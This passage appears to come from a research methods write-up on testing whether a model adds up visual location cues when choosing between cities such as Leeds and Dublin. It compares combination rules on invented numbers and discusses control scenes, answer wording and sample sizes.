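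6. Compare a calibrated sum, a weighted sum, a weighted sum with an interaction for each pair of cues, and a single-cue rule that also has fitted weights. A random forest would show how much any rule could predict from the same measurements.

For n cues, the calibrated prediction becomes

s_all = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − (n − 1)s₀

where each s from s₁ to sₙ is the log-odds with only that cue added to the neutral scene.

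At least one blur level should leave the sign stronger than any single opposing cue but weaker than all the opposing cues combined, since this is the range where the rules give different answers.

Some scenes should serve as controls, as the cars and umbrellas did in the colour experiment. If the researcher adds an object that favours neither place, such as a plain litter bin, neither the prediction nor the model's answer should change. If the answer does change, the editing itself is probably supplying evidence.

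The wording of the answers also affects their measured probabilities. In a small check, Barua and colleagues found that Gemma3 gave the two supplied answers a combined probability of about 3 in 100 million, partly because it was more likely to begin with a capital letter. Starting its reply with "The answer is" raised this to about 60%. They also averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, so scores for answers of different lengths are only approximately log-odds. Labelling the two cities A and B, and asking again with the labels swapped, would avoid both problems.

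This tests whether the model adds up its own estimates, which could be wrong. To check them, the researcher could count how often each cue appears in, say, 1,000 street photographs from each city. The counts give the true likelihood ratios. Counting how often the cues appear together would show how large the interactions should be.

### One prediction in numbers

Suppose the model gives these log-odds for a scene with Leeds and Dublin as the candidates. All the numbers are invented.

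| Version of the scene | Log-odds | Evidence from the added cue |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral street | 0.5 bits, Dublin | |
| Shop sign added | 3.5 bits, Dublin | 3 bits, Dublin |
| House fronts added | 1.5 bits, Leeds | 2 bits, Leeds |
| Road markings added | 1 bit, Leeds | 1.5 bits, Leeds |
| Street furniture added | 0.5 bits, Leeds | 1 bit, Leeds |

The sign provides 3 bits, more than any other single cue but less than the 4.5 bits from the other three together. When the picture contains all four cues, the calibrated sum is 0.5 + 3 − 4.5 = −1, or 1 bit in favour of Leeds.

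The other predictions depend on the results from the scenes with two cues. If those results suggested a weight of 1.2 for signs and 0.6 for everything else, the weighted sum would be 0.5 + 3.6 − 2.7 = 1.4 bits in favor of Dublin. If they instead showed that the weights were all 1, but that each pair of the three cues for Leeds overlapped by 0.4 bits, the three overlaps would reduce the combined value of those cues to 3.3 bits, and the total would be 0.2 bits in favor of Dublin.

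| Rule | Probability of Dublin with all four cues |
|---|---|
| Calibrated sum | 33% |
| Sum with overlapping cues | 53% |
| Weighted sum | 73% |
| Strongest cue only | 92% |

Three of the four rules favour Dublin, so the answer alone would do little to distinguish them. Their predictions for the probability of answering Dublin are about 20 percentage points apart, and a researcher could estimate that probability from 200 repeated answers with a standard error of at most 3.5 points.

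A probability between the extremes could still come from switching, as it did with the ruler, because a model that reasons before answering might follow the sign in some attempts and the houses in others. To rule this out, some scenes should have three candidates, one of them a compromise. Suppose one cue gives place A 60%, place B 5% and place C 35%, while another gives A 5%, B 60% and C 35%. With equal priors and independent cues, an observer who combines them multiplies the two probabilities for each place and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives C 67%. A model that used one cue in each attempt would answer C at most 35% of the time, and never if it always took that cue's first choice.

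Open-weight models are the easiest to test because the researcher can read their probabilities directly. With most closed models, the researcher would have to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers, and 200 answers to each of 40 versions of 100 scenes comes to 800,000 answers per model. Strong cues are also hard to measure this way. With 200 answers, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 bits when the true probability is 50%, but about 1 bit when it is 99%, which is as large as the effect of some weak cues. The researcher would therefore need signs and scenes that keep the model's probabilities away from 0% and 100%.
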